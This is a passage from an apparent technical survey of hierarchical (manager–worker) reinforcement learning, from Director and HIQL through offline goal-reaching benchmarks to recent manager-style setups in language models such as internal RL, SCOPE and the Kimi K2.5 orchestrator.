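A code consists of eight choices with eight options each, so there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible codes. The manager makes these eight choices instead of setting 1,024 numbers. Hafner and colleagues also tried a manager that set the 1,024 numbers directly. It worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed where reward was sparser.

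Director's manager and worker train on imagined sequences of 16 steps, which the world model generates from states in the agent's memory. Each sequence covers only two of the manager's decisions, so a value network estimates the reward that would follow. The current worker acts in every imagined sequence, so the manager never learns from an outdated worker's responses and Director doesn't need HIRO's relabelling. Old experience still trains the world model, because it stays valid for that purpose whichever worker produced it.

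The manager learns from the environment reward plus a small exploration bonus for reaching states that the autoencoder reconstructs badly:

bonus = ‖ decoded state − actual state ‖²

Director's bonus shrinks as states become familiar, like the bonus in random network distillation. FuN's manager had no basis for choosing goals until the agent found a reward, but Director's manager can look for unfamiliar states from the start.

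The worker's reward for being in state *s* with goal *g* is

r = (g · s) / m²

where *m* is the larger of the lengths of *g* and *s*. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the goal is (3, 4). The worker earns 1 at (3, 4), 0.5 at (6, 8), which is too far in the right direction, and 0.2 at (0.6, 0.8), which is not far enough. An ordinary cosine would give 1 in all three cases. Director's goals are therefore destinations, unlike FuN's directions.

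Rewarding the worker for its closeness to the goal, as HIRO does, worked much worse, although in the HIRO experiments the cosine reward did badly. The difference in goal spaces probably explains this. HIRO's goals were a robot's coordinates, whereas much of a 1,024-number latent state may be irrelevant to the manager's objective. Hafner and colleagues suggest that, with a reward based on g · s, the manager can make the worker ignore part of the state by setting the corresponding numbers in the goal to zero.

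### Mazes and coloured pads

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a harder version of the ant maze. HIRO had received the ant's coordinates and a reward based on the ant's distance from the target. Director received only images from a first-person camera and readings from the ant's joint sensors, and it was rewarded only while the ant touched the goal. Episodes lasted 3,000 steps, or one minute of simulated time.

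They compared Director with DreamerV2, on which they had built it, and Plan2Explore, which adds a bonus for reaching states where several learned models' predictions differ. Both are flat agents that also learn world models. Over five runs per maze, Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four sizes, while DreamerV2 succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore made some progress in the smallest maze, but its erratic movements often flipped the robot over.

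In the second task, the agent moves a square around a screen and has to step on coloured pads in the right order. It earns 10 points for completing the sequence and nothing for individual pads. With three pads, it only has to find out whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise, but with six there are 120 possible circular orders.

| Pads | DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | Director |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sometimes found the sequence | Much better than DreamerV2 | Learned the task |
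| 4 | Failed | Earned some reward | Learned the task |
| 5 | Failed | Struggled | Learned the task |
| 6 | Failed | Failed | Learned the task |

These rewards are much sparser than in most earlier tests of hierarchy, and a flat agent with an exploration bonus did not succeed. But its bonus differed from Director's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. A more informative test varied which level of Director received its bonus. In the ant maze, the agent learned successfully only if the manager received the bonus, and giving it to the worker as well made the leg movements too chaotic. This fits the conclusion of the 2019 ant experiments that hierarchy helps mainly through exploration, though the hierarchy failed without a novelty bonus.

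### Giving the worker the task reward

Hafner and colleagues also ran Director on standard benchmarks, including 55 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks, most of which need little long-term planning. When its worker learned only from goals, Director solved a wide range of them but fell somewhat short of DreamerV2 overall. Adding the environment reward to the worker's own, at half the weight, closed the gap and raised Director's median Atari score above DreamerV2's. FuN's worker had also done better with both rewards. Reward hiding seems to hurt performance where success depends on details that the manager's goals are too coarse to specify.

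The world model can decode the goals set by Director's manager into images, so a person can see them. In one ant maze, the goals showed first a purple wall halfway along the route, then the reward object, and then the wall behind it. In Crafter, they showed more wood and new tools in the inventory and, at nightfall, a cave to hide in. For a walking robot, they showed a forward-leaning pose over a moving floor, and the worker chose the leg movements.

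In *Pong*, the manager's goal image showed a higher score on the scoreboard. The worker could reach this goal only by winning points, so its intrinsic reward became a version of the environment reward. Dayan and Hinton's command to search a region worked similarly. A sensible goal image therefore doesn't prove that the manager has broken the task down.

Director's manager learns which goals bring reward, but it has no separate model of where each goal leads. *Forecaster* (2023) keeps Director's manager and worker and adds a world model that predicts over longer stretches of time, so the manager can compare several possible futures before choosing a goal.

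### One value function, two policies

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) is a method for training a manager and worker offline, meaning entirely from recordings. The agent cannot experiment while it learns, so any benefit from the hierarchy can't come from better exploration. The recordings contain no rewards, so the agent instead has to learn to reach any state a user might choose as a goal.

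HIQL (hierarchical implicit Q-learning) first learns a value V(s, g) for every state and goal. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so without discounting the value is minus the number of steps remaining. The recordings include detours, which would lower the estimates if HIQL simply averaged over them. HIQL therefore gives more weight to errors that would raise an estimate than to errors that would lower it, which moves the estimates towards the best outcomes in the data. In an environment with random events, this can make the estimates too high, because some of those outcomes may be due to luck rather than the agent's actions.

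Both policies come from this one value function. The manager learns to predict the state *k* steps ahead in a recording, and the worker learns to predict the next action. Each imitates some examples more strongly than others:

manager's weight = exp( β [ V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g) ] )

worker's weight = exp( β [ V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ) ] )

With β = 1, a recorded stretch that raises the value by 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. The manager is trained to make progress towards the final goal *g*, while the worker is trained to make progress towards the subgoal and never receives *g*. In practice the manager predicts a compressed version of the subgoal, which HIQL takes from inside the value network.

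Only the worker needs training data that includes the recorded agent's actions. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three-quarters of the recordings, HIQL's success rate in one large ant maze stayed at about 88%. In a larger maze, it fell from 53% to 38%.

### Why distant values mislead

Park and colleagues argue that a manager and a worker can make better use of a value function than a single policy. In their account, when the goal is far away, a single step barely changes the value, so small errors in the estimates can hide which step is better. A subgoal several steps away changes the value by more, so the manager can judge it more easily. The worker then only needs values for a nearby subgoal, which are more accurate.

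They illustrate this on a line where the agent can step left or right. Suppose the goal is 50 steps to the right and each estimated value has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the distance.

- **A flat agent** compares a state 49 steps from the goal with one 51 steps away. The true values differ by 2, but the error in that difference has a standard deviation of about 7.1. The agent picks the wrong direction 39% of the time.
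- **A manager** with k = 7 compares states 43 and 57 steps away. The values now differ by 14 and the error is about the same size, so it errs 2.5% of the time.
- **A worker** with a subgoal 7 steps away compares states 6 and 8 steps from it. The values differ by 2, the error has a standard deviation of 1, and it errs 2.3% of the time.

The hierarchy therefore goes the wrong way at most about 5% of the time. The bound rises to about 29% when subgoals are either 2 or 25 steps away, because one of the two levels then has to make a comparison nearly as hard as before.

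The calculation assumes that errors in different states are independent. A neural network is likely to make similar errors in neighbouring states, and these would partly cancel when a flat agent compares them, so the real advantage may be smaller. But when Park and colleagues tested trained agents in mazes not seen in training, HIQL chose the correct action 60% of the time for goals at least 50 steps away, compared with 47% for a flat agent.

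HIQL also reached its goals more often. The table gives average scores out of 100 over eight runs. The flat agent used a similar learning method, and the imitation hierarchy had two levels but no value function.

| Task | Flat agent | Imitation hierarchy | HIQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large ant maze | 51 | 64 | 88 |
| Largest ant maze | 22 | 39 | 53 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 39 | 32 | 65 |
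| CALVIN, four robot-arm tasks in a row | 8 | 3 | 44 |

The CALVIN scores varied greatly between runs, but the maze results clearly show that a hierarchy can help an agent that does not explore, which the 2019 experiments had not tested.

### When the manager is the weak part

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a broader set of offline tests, with 85 datasets from eight types of environment. HIQL did well in many of the mazes but reached the goal only 12% of the time when steering a simulated humanoid through the giant maze, which can take 3,000 steps.

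*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traced such failures to the manager. The same trained worker had high success rates when an ideal manager supplied its subgoals, but not when HIQL's own manager did. At these distances, even subgoals were hard to rank.

Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. Discounting shrinks the difference between distant states until it is smaller than the network's errors. One remedy is to treat *k* recorded steps as a single step when learning values. If a subgoal is Δ steps closer to a goal that is *d* steps away, the gain in value is then roughly

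γ^((d − Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1 − γ)

The first factor falls as the goal gets further away, and a larger *k* slows the fall. But a larger *k* also shrinks the second factor, which makes nearby states harder to tell apart. With γ = 0.99 and a subgoal 25 steps closer to the goal, the formula gives these gains:

| Steps to the goal | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 17.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.93 |

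The 2025 method, OTA, uses one value of *k* for each task. GITA, by Dutenhefner and colleagues, trains a single value network for many values of *k* and averages the resulting weights on each recorded subgoal, so the *k* that shows the clearest progress has the most influence. Across the OGBench tasks they tested, GITA's average success rate was 25 percentage points higher than HIQL's and 7 points higher than OTA's.

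GITA trains its worker exactly as HIQL does. The comparison between them, together with the ideal-manager test, is some of the best evidence that a manager's choices matter. Dilokthanakul and colleagues' manager contributed little, but their worker could also learn from the environment reward. HIQL's worker receives no information about the final goal, so it depends entirely on its manager.

### Training a flat policy from subgoals

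If predicting good subgoals is the main difficulty, another solution is to avoid predicting them. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, first tested whether clearer value comparisons fully explained HIQL's success. They trained a flat policy by judging its actions on progress towards a manager's subgoals. In a large ant maze it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat policy and 90% for a version of HIQL. Clearer comparisons therefore accounted for about half of the gap between the ordinary flat policy and HIQL.

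Zhou and Kao attribute much of the rest to the recordings. A recorded action is usually a good way to reach a state that came soon afterwards, but is much less likely to be a good way to reach a distant goal. HIQL's worker trains only on nearby goals, so many of its training examples are good.

Their method, SAW (subgoal advantage-weighted policy bootstrapping), transfers this advantage to a flat policy:

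1. It learns a value function, as HIQL does.
2. It trains a worker to reach nearby states from the recordings.
3. It trains a flat policy to reach distant goals. For a state *s* and goal *g*, it takes a later state *w* from the same recording and pushes the flat policy's action probabilities towards those the worker would use to reach *w*.

The strength of the push is exp(β [V(w, g) − V(s, g)]), so the flat policy copies the worker more closely when *w* is on the way to the goal. With β = 1, a subgoal that raises the value by 2 counts about 20 times as much as one that lowers it by 1. The flat policy also learns directly from the values of single actions, and after training it acts alone.

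Zhou and Kao compared SAW's success rates with the published OGBench results for HIQL:

| Task | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ant, large maze | 91% | 90% |
| Ant, giant maze | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 6% | 40% |
| Robot arm, drawers, windows and buttons | 38% | 63% |
| Ant with camera images, large maze | 53% | 82% |
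| Robot arm with camera images, two cubes | 39% | 40% |

In the ant and humanoid mazes without camera images, SAW gained most over HIQL at the longest distances, where a manager might seem most useful. HIQL's compressed subgoals appear to be part of its problem, since SAW did worse when Zhou and Kao made its worker use them. But HIQL failed in the giant mazes when it had to predict uncompressed subgoals. A manager needs subgoals simple enough to predict, and simplifying them can remove information the worker needs.

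SAW is still a feudal method during training because its worker learns to reach subgoals. It replaces the manager with subgoals taken from the recorded data and a rule for weighting them. The results are therefore stronger evidence against learning to generate subgoals than against using them.

### Reaching distant goals without subgoals

Some flat agents have reached distant goals without using subgoals, even during training. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent one difficult goal and let it practise in the environment, with no rewards or demonstrations. The agent used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two networks. One turns a state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state into a vector ψ(f). Training raises the dot product φ · ψ for states that followed the action and lowers it for states from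 elsewhere in the agent's experience.

If the true future state scores 2 and three unrelated states each score 0, the networks give the true state a probability of e² / (e² + 3), or 71%. Training raises this probability towards 100%. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for its goal. The agent can learn before its first success, because even an episode that misses the goal shows which states follow which actions.

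The four tasks were putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins, inserting a peg in a hole and crossing a spiral maze. An agent that moved at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot-arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes on the lid task, 9,329 on the block task, 15,895 on the peg task and 11,724 in the maze. All five runs went on to solve the robot-arm tasks. RIS, a method that trains a policy with predicted halfway subgoals, rarely reached any goal except in the maze.

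Before it had completed the task, the agent learned to move its gripper, then to push the object and then to pick it up, without being told that these steps were useful. Liu and colleagues don't know why this works. The agent explored much less effectively when one network replaced the two separate ones, so the way it represents states seems to matter.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used the same kind of learning with much deeper networks. They measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied that number by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long ant mazes and by more than 50 on some humanoid tasks.

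Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with a 16-layer network walked there upright. With 256 layers, the humanoid learned to vault over a maze wall. In an ant maze, the 4-layer network's values mostly reflected straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network's values reflected distance along the corridors. The deeper network had learned some of the large-scale structure that a manager might otherwise provide.

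Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience to separate exploration from learning ability, much as the 2019 researchers had trained a flat agent on HIRO's experience. The deep network learned far more than the shallow one from experience collected by a deep agent, but both did badly with experience collected by a shallow agent. Depth therefore improved both the experience an agent collected and what it could learn from it.

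Their main comparisons were with other flat agents, so they don't show that depth can replace a manager. The benefit also depended on practice in the environment, since there was little evidence that deeper networks helped on OGBench's recordings. Every contrastive agent here was given its goal, whereas Director, like Dayan and Hinton's agent, had to find an unknown source of reward.

### Who leads on OGBench

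More data alone doesn't remove the need for a hierarchy. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) recorded up to a billion steps for some of OGBench's hardest tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Four standard flat methods stopped improving well short of full success, and none could rearrange eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem either.

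They blame the number of steps to the goal. With more steps, errors build up because each one-step update relies on another estimate, and the best action becomes a more complicated function of the state and goal. Updates that span many steps reduce the buildup of errors, and a manager can reduce both problems. Their two-level method, SHARSA, generally improved the most with more data.

In September 2026, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, overtook SHARSA's average with a flat method called DCRL. It splits each recorded route in half, then splits the halves, and continues down to single steps. It learns values for the shortest pieces first and combines them:

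V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

Here *w* is the midpoint, and the value of a route is γ raised to its length. A route of 1,024 steps can be built in only 10 rounds of combining, so errors have fewer chances to build up. When Jeon and Lee trained the long routes first instead of the short ones, success in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. A separate update joins pieces of different recordings to find shorter routes.

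They compared success rates on five of the hardest tasks. The multi-step agent is a flat one whose updates span many steps.

| Task | Multi-step, flat | HIQL | SHARSA | DCRL, flat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 78% | 25% | 42% | 93% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 92% | 12% | 90% | 100% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 53% | 4% | 55% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 21% | 62% | 74% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
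| Average | 49% | 21% | 55% | 64% |

Even the simpler flat agent nearly matched SHARSA's average, which suggests that much of a hierarchy's advantage on long tasks comes from shortening the chain of updates. The comparison doesn't include GITA, which appeared a month later and was tested mainly on OGBench's standard datasets, so it is unclear whether the best hierarchical method or the best flat one is ahead overall.

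Hierarchies still have a clear lead in moving cubes. The cube tasks take fewer steps than the giant humanoid maze, so distance to the goal can't be the whole reason. Jeon and Lee leave the question open, but one possibility is that moving several cubes means repeating the same short skill in different combinations, which is where theoretical results predict that a hierarchy should help.

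## Managers and workers in language models, 2024 to 2026

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When researchers fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, it also explores one token at a time, so sparse rewards are hard to find even though earlier training gives the model a good starting policy. A manager that makes a few larger choices could help.

Several recent systems add a manager, but they copy the division of labour in feudal reinforcement learning more often than its reward scheme. In some, the worker earns reward for reaching subgoals, as in Dayan and Hinton's maze. In others, the worker only imitates recordings, or doesn't learn at all while the manager trains.

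### A manager inside the network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a manager to steer another network, the base model, by changing its internal activations. The base model is small and predicts actions rather than words, but it learns as a language model does, by predicting what comes next in a sequence.

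The sequences are recordings of expert agents that visit coloured squares in a particular order, a variation on the coloured-pad task that Director learned. They contain no rewards and no labels for what the agent was trying to reach. The test tasks are longer than the recorded ones:

| | Grid | Simulated ant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arena | 7 × 7 squares | 4 × 4 squares |
| Colours | 8 | 4 |
| Colours visited per recording | 6 | 3 |
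| Colours to visit in the test | 12 | 4 |
| Step limit | 100 | 500 |

In the grid recordings, the colours always appear in the same four pairs, so each pair counts as one subgoal, and the test chains six subgoals. Both tests join subgoals in orders that never occur in the recorded tasks. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise, and a wrong colour ends the episode.

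Kobayashi and colleagues first checked whether the base model tracked subgoals. In the grid, a simple classifier could identify the current subgoal about 50% of the time using activations from the middle layers onwards, compared with 30% using those from the early layers. Guessing among the four subgoals would be right about 25% of the time.

They then changed the activations. If *e* is the list of 256 activations at a middle layer, the controller replaces it with

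e + U e

where U is a matrix. They trained a separate matrix for each subgoal, using the correct labels. Switching these matrices on in the right order solved the longer tasks with a high success rate, without any further training of the base model.

### Learning when to switch

Most recordings don't come with labels, so a second network, the metacontroller, has to discover the commands for itself. While it learns, it has access to each whole recording, including what happens later. At every step:

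1. It proposes a code, z̃, which is a list of eight numbers.
2. A switch, β, mixes the proposal with the previous code: z(t) = β z̃(t) + (1 − β) z(t − 1).
3. A decoder turns the resulting code into the matrix U, which steers the base model.

With β = 0 the old code stays in force, and with β = 1 the new one replaces it. Training keeps the base model's weights fixed and adjusts the metacontroller to minimise

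error in predicting actions + α × information cost

The information penalty measures how far the distribution of proposals departs from a standard bell curve. A proposal can convey something about the rest of the recording only if its distribution departs from that curve. When the switch is at 0, the proposal has no effect, so its distribution can match the curve and incur no penalty. Sending one code per subgoal and holding it until the next therefore keeps the penalty low.

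The metacontroller learned to keep its switch close to 0 or 1 and to turn it on almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoal, although the training objective had no separate penalty for switching. Option-critic's options, by contrast, shrank towards single steps unless the designer added a margin.

Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, warns that agents that decide for themselves when a goal is finished can fail in the same way, or in the opposite way, by never ending a goal. The information penalty seems to prevent both failures in the metacontroller, but only when the base model is frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, most values of α led to a single switch at the start of the sequence.

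### Reinforcement learning on internal commands

The agent can't use a metacontroller that relies on future information to learn a new task, so Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that proposes codes with a policy that uses only past information. This policy, the manager, learns from the environment reward while the base model, the decoder and the switch stay fixed. They rounded β to 0 or 1, so the manager chooses a new code only when the switch turns on. In the grid test, it should need roughly six decisions instead of dozens.

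They compared this method, internal reinforcement learning, with four others:

| Method | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | High success rate |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO | Failed to learn |
| A new code at every step | Some early success, but no lasting improvement |
| Base model and metacontroller trained together | Stayed near zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method that finds subgoals in recordings | Stayed near zero |

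GRPO, a standard method for fine-tuning language models, reinforces attempts that score better than others in the same group. The base model had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the test by sampling individual actions, so nearly every group contained only failures and gave GRPO nothing to reinforce. The results cover 30 runs of each method.

The version that chose a new code at every step is the most informative comparison. It used the same kind of frozen base model and started with a fairly high success rate, so it explored well enough to find rewards. It failed because it couldn't turn those successes into a better policy. In these tasks, long commands clearly helped with credit assignment as well as exploration. In the 2019 ant experiments, by contrast, hierarchy had helped mainly through exploration, and FeUdal Networks had lost little when its goal horizon was cut to one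 step.

The base model never receives any reward, even for obeying. As in GRILL, the worker learned by imitation, and the metacontroller then found internal changes that trigger behaviour the worker already knew. The control is imperfect. Switching on a code for "go to blue" partway through an episode raised the ant's chance of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in the recordings, the chance rose from 10% to 24%.

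Kobayashi and colleagues warn that they designed the tasks around reusable subgoals and that larger models still need testing. The approach follows Schmidhuber's plan in *On Learning to Think*, in which a network first learns to predict and a controller then learns to exploit the network's internals.

### Subgoals from a language model, supplied once

In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) used a language model to divide up example games and then trained a much smaller manager and worker. They call the worker an employee. They tested the pair on TextCraft, a text-only game based on Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, follows recipes and earns a reward only for making the final item.

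The language model receives 50 example games, writes two short programs, and is not used again. One program splits any game into subgoals, and the other checks whether the agent has reached a subgoal. For a birch trapdoor, the subgoals are one log, six planks and then the trapdoor.

Both levels first imitate the examples, about 500,000 computer-generated games with 10% random actions. They then practise in a simulation:

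- **The employee** learns from attempts that reach the current subgoal. Shorter attempts count for more, and success at the final goal doesn't matter.
- **The manager** learns from sequences of subgoals that produce the final item, with a preference for shorter sequences. Its simulation runs the trained employee. If the employee can't reach a subgoal in time, the manager is back where it started.

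This is reward hiding in nearly its original form. The employee finishes training before the manager begins practising, which also avoids the moving-worker problem.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| SCOPE | 56% |
| SCOPE with handmade subgoals | 58% |
| ADaPT, a hierarchical agent built on GPT-3.5 | 52% |
| ADaPT with GPT-4o | 58% |
| Flat agent | 28% |
| Employee with a fixed list of subgoals | 24% |
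| SCOPE with 25% of item names scrambled | 9% |

SCOPE has only 11 million parameters and finishes a game in 3 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for ADaPT. But unlike ADaPT, SCOPE trained on half a million example games, and the models ADaPT used are now several generations old.

The flat agent is a better test of the hierarchy, because it had the employee's architecture and training but pursued the final item directly. SCOPE doubled its success rate. The employee with a fixed list of subgoals did no better than the flat agent, although the list came from successful games. When the employee missed a subgoal, nothing adjusted the plan. A trained manager learned to choose subgoals that its employee could reach. These results are good evidence that the manager's choices mattered, though they come from one game and Lu and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs.

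Small improvements in the employee's success rate on each subgoal compound over a game. If a game needs five subgoals and the employee reaches each with probability 0.8, it completes all five 33% of the time. At 0.9, it does so 59% of the time.

Bad subgoals can do a lot of harm under reward hiding. In the scrambled version, Lu and colleagues replaced some item names in the subgoals with others, using the same replacements in training and testing. With a quarter of the names changed, the agent did much worse than one with no subgoals.

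### Naming the subgoal and writing its reward

In SCOPE, the employee's reward simply records whether it reached the subgoal. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, had a language model write a more detailed reward for each subgoal. Their system, SKILL-LR, works in four stages:

1. A language model proposes several lists of subgoals. The researchers train an agent with each list and keep the best. For a task called DoorKey, it was "pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal".
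2. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, looks at the screen and identifies which subgoal is currently active.
3. The language model writes several reward formulas that depend on the active subgoal, and then selects one after the researchers have checked that they work.
4. A recurrent network uses the formula's output to predict the episode's return. The agent's reward at each step is the change in that prediction.

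For example, if picking up the key raises the predicted return from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 immediately instead of waiting until it reaches the goal.

SKILL-LR trains one policy with PPO, a common policy gradient method. The policy resembles a feudal worker because it earns reward for progress on the active subgoal, but the subgoals follow a fixed order, and no manager learns to choose them.

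Shoaeinaeini and Harrison compared SKILL-LR with PPO trained on the environment reward alone and with three ways of spreading a final reward over earlier steps. These were RUDDER, which uses the raw states and actions; LaRe, which uses features that a language model suggests; and a "global" version of SKILL-LR, which evaluates every action against the whole task. On DoorKey, over four runs, the subgoals made learning faster but did not improve the final policy. SKILL-LR learned fastest and came close to the best possible return within a few hundred thousand frames. Plain PPO was slowest, but in some cases ended about 5% higher.

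In the harder Unlock-to-Unlock, the agent has to use one key to reach a second key and a second door. SKILL-LR did best, and plain PPO improved slowly. The global version and LaRe completed only one of three runs, and RUDDER completed none. Their return predictors became numerically unstable, so these failures are better evidence about the predictors than about the value of subgoals.

The DoorKey comparison with the global version is more useful because both versions used rewards from a language model, but only one took the active subgoal into account. It suggests that a sequence of subgoals can help a single policy without a learned manager. However, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained CLIP using the simulator's internal record of keys and doors, which plain PPO did not have.

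A language model can also write rewards for both levels of a two-level agent. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to control how an agent carries out a task. The worker receives one reward for completing its subtask and another for following instructions, such as staying away from a stool while fetching an egg. The manager receives the task reward plus a reward for choosing subtasks in the preferred order.

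These workers are rewarded both for obeying and for how they obey. Among the agents that completed a simulated kitchen task of moving apples and eggs, 62.5% followed both kinds of instruction perfectly. None did when the language model had to write a single reward that couldn't refer to the current or previous subtask. Both sets of agents had two levels, so this is evidence for separate rewards rather than for hierarchy itself.

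### How long a subgoal should last

Some networks reason by updating their internal state many times before they answer, instead of writing out their steps. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with a slow module and a fast one. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The slow module influences the fast one but doesn't set it explicit subgoals.

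Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, added subgoals modelled on those of FeUdal Networks. Every *P* steps, the slow module produces a direction, *g*, which influences each update of the fast module until the next one. The training objective includes a penalty for failing to follow it:

loss = loss on the puzzle + λ Σ [1 − cos(Δz, g)]

Here Δz is the change in the fast module's state while the subgoal was active. With λ = 0.05, this is a weak version of a reward for obedience. But the network learns from puzzles with known answers, so it has no environment to explore and no rare reward to find.

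| Steps per subgoal | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---:|
| No subgoals | 1.640 |
| 1 | 1.674 |
| 2 | 1.638 |
| 3 | 1.544 |
| 3, average of five runs | 1.595 |
| 4, average of five runs | 1.601 |

Chadha concludes that keeping a subgoal for three to six steps works best and that changing it at every step is worse than having none. Even at eight steps, the loss stayed below 1.6. A direction plausibly needs a few steps to have an effect, but the evidence is weak. The standard deviation between runs at *P* = 3 was 0.045, larger than the gap between one-step subgoals and none. The low figure of 1.544 was close to the best of the five repeated runs, and their average beats the version without subgoals by only one standard deviation.

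These losses also come from the training puzzles. On a separate set, three-step subgoals lowered the loss from 2.316 to 2.308, or about 0.4%.

Chadha also replaced the learned directions with random ones, the kind of test that was missing for FeUdal Networks. The test used λ = 0.10, where the subgoals no longer helped. The loss was 1.327 with learned directions, 1.230 with random ones and 1.227 with none, so learned directions can raise the loss when the penalty is too strong. Without the same test at λ = 0.05, it isn't clear whether the modest benefit there comes from what the slow module learned.

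### How much HRM's two levels contribute

The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested the original HRM independently. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a score of 32% on hidden tasks, compared with the 41% that HRM's creators had reported on public ones.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that gap.

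An outer loop mattered much more. It feeds the network's answer back in so that the network can improve it. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single pass than one trained without the loop.

The Tiny Recursive Model provides similar evidence with a simpler design, a single network with about 7 million parameters, a quarter of HRM's size. ARC Prize puts its score at about 45% on the same benchmark. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes HRM's gains mainly to repeated processing. HRM has no subgoals and no reward for obedience, so these results don't test feudal learning, but HRM is another two-level system that did well mostly for reasons other than its hierarchy.

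### Training a model to direct other agents

Language models can now pass parts of a task to other agents, usually copies of themselves. Developers often specify this arrangement in a prompt. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 as a manager, or "orchestrator", whose available actions include creating subagents. According to the company's paper *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 steps, without fixed roles or a hand-designed workflow.

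Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are earlier versions of the model with frozen weights. According to a summary in the Prompt Engineering Guide, the orchestrator's training treats their work as observations from the environment. Freezing the subagents keeps the orchestrator's learning problem stable. It also avoids a credit assignment problem, because a correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent did its part well.

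The subagents therefore earn no reward for following instructions during this training. They do so because of what the model learned earlier. Jameson trained his pole-balancing manager similarly, except that his frozen worker had first practised following the kind of command that manager would give.

An orchestrator can also end up running only a single agent, which InfoQ (2026) calls "serial collapse". This resembles option-critic's tendency to let one option do everything. To prevent serial collapse, Moonshot AI rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents as well as for completing the work. That reward could lead it to create subagents that achieve nothing, so training also uses a measure called "critical steps". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this measure as a way to tell real parallel progress from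 padding.

Of the industrial systems in that survey, Kimi is the only one whose developer, Moonshot AI, explicitly discloses training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, and the public details aren't enough to reproduce the training. The main benefit it describes is speed from subagents working at the same time, which is different from making a rare reward easier to find.

Other researchers do the reverse and train subagents for a main model that stays frozen. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes QAgent, a search agent that finds documents for such a model. In its second stage of training, QAgent receives a reward of 1 if the main model answers the question correctly with those documents and 0 otherwise. This is the opposite of reward hiding. The subagent can learn which documents help the main model, but a good search gets no reward if the main model then answers incorrectly.
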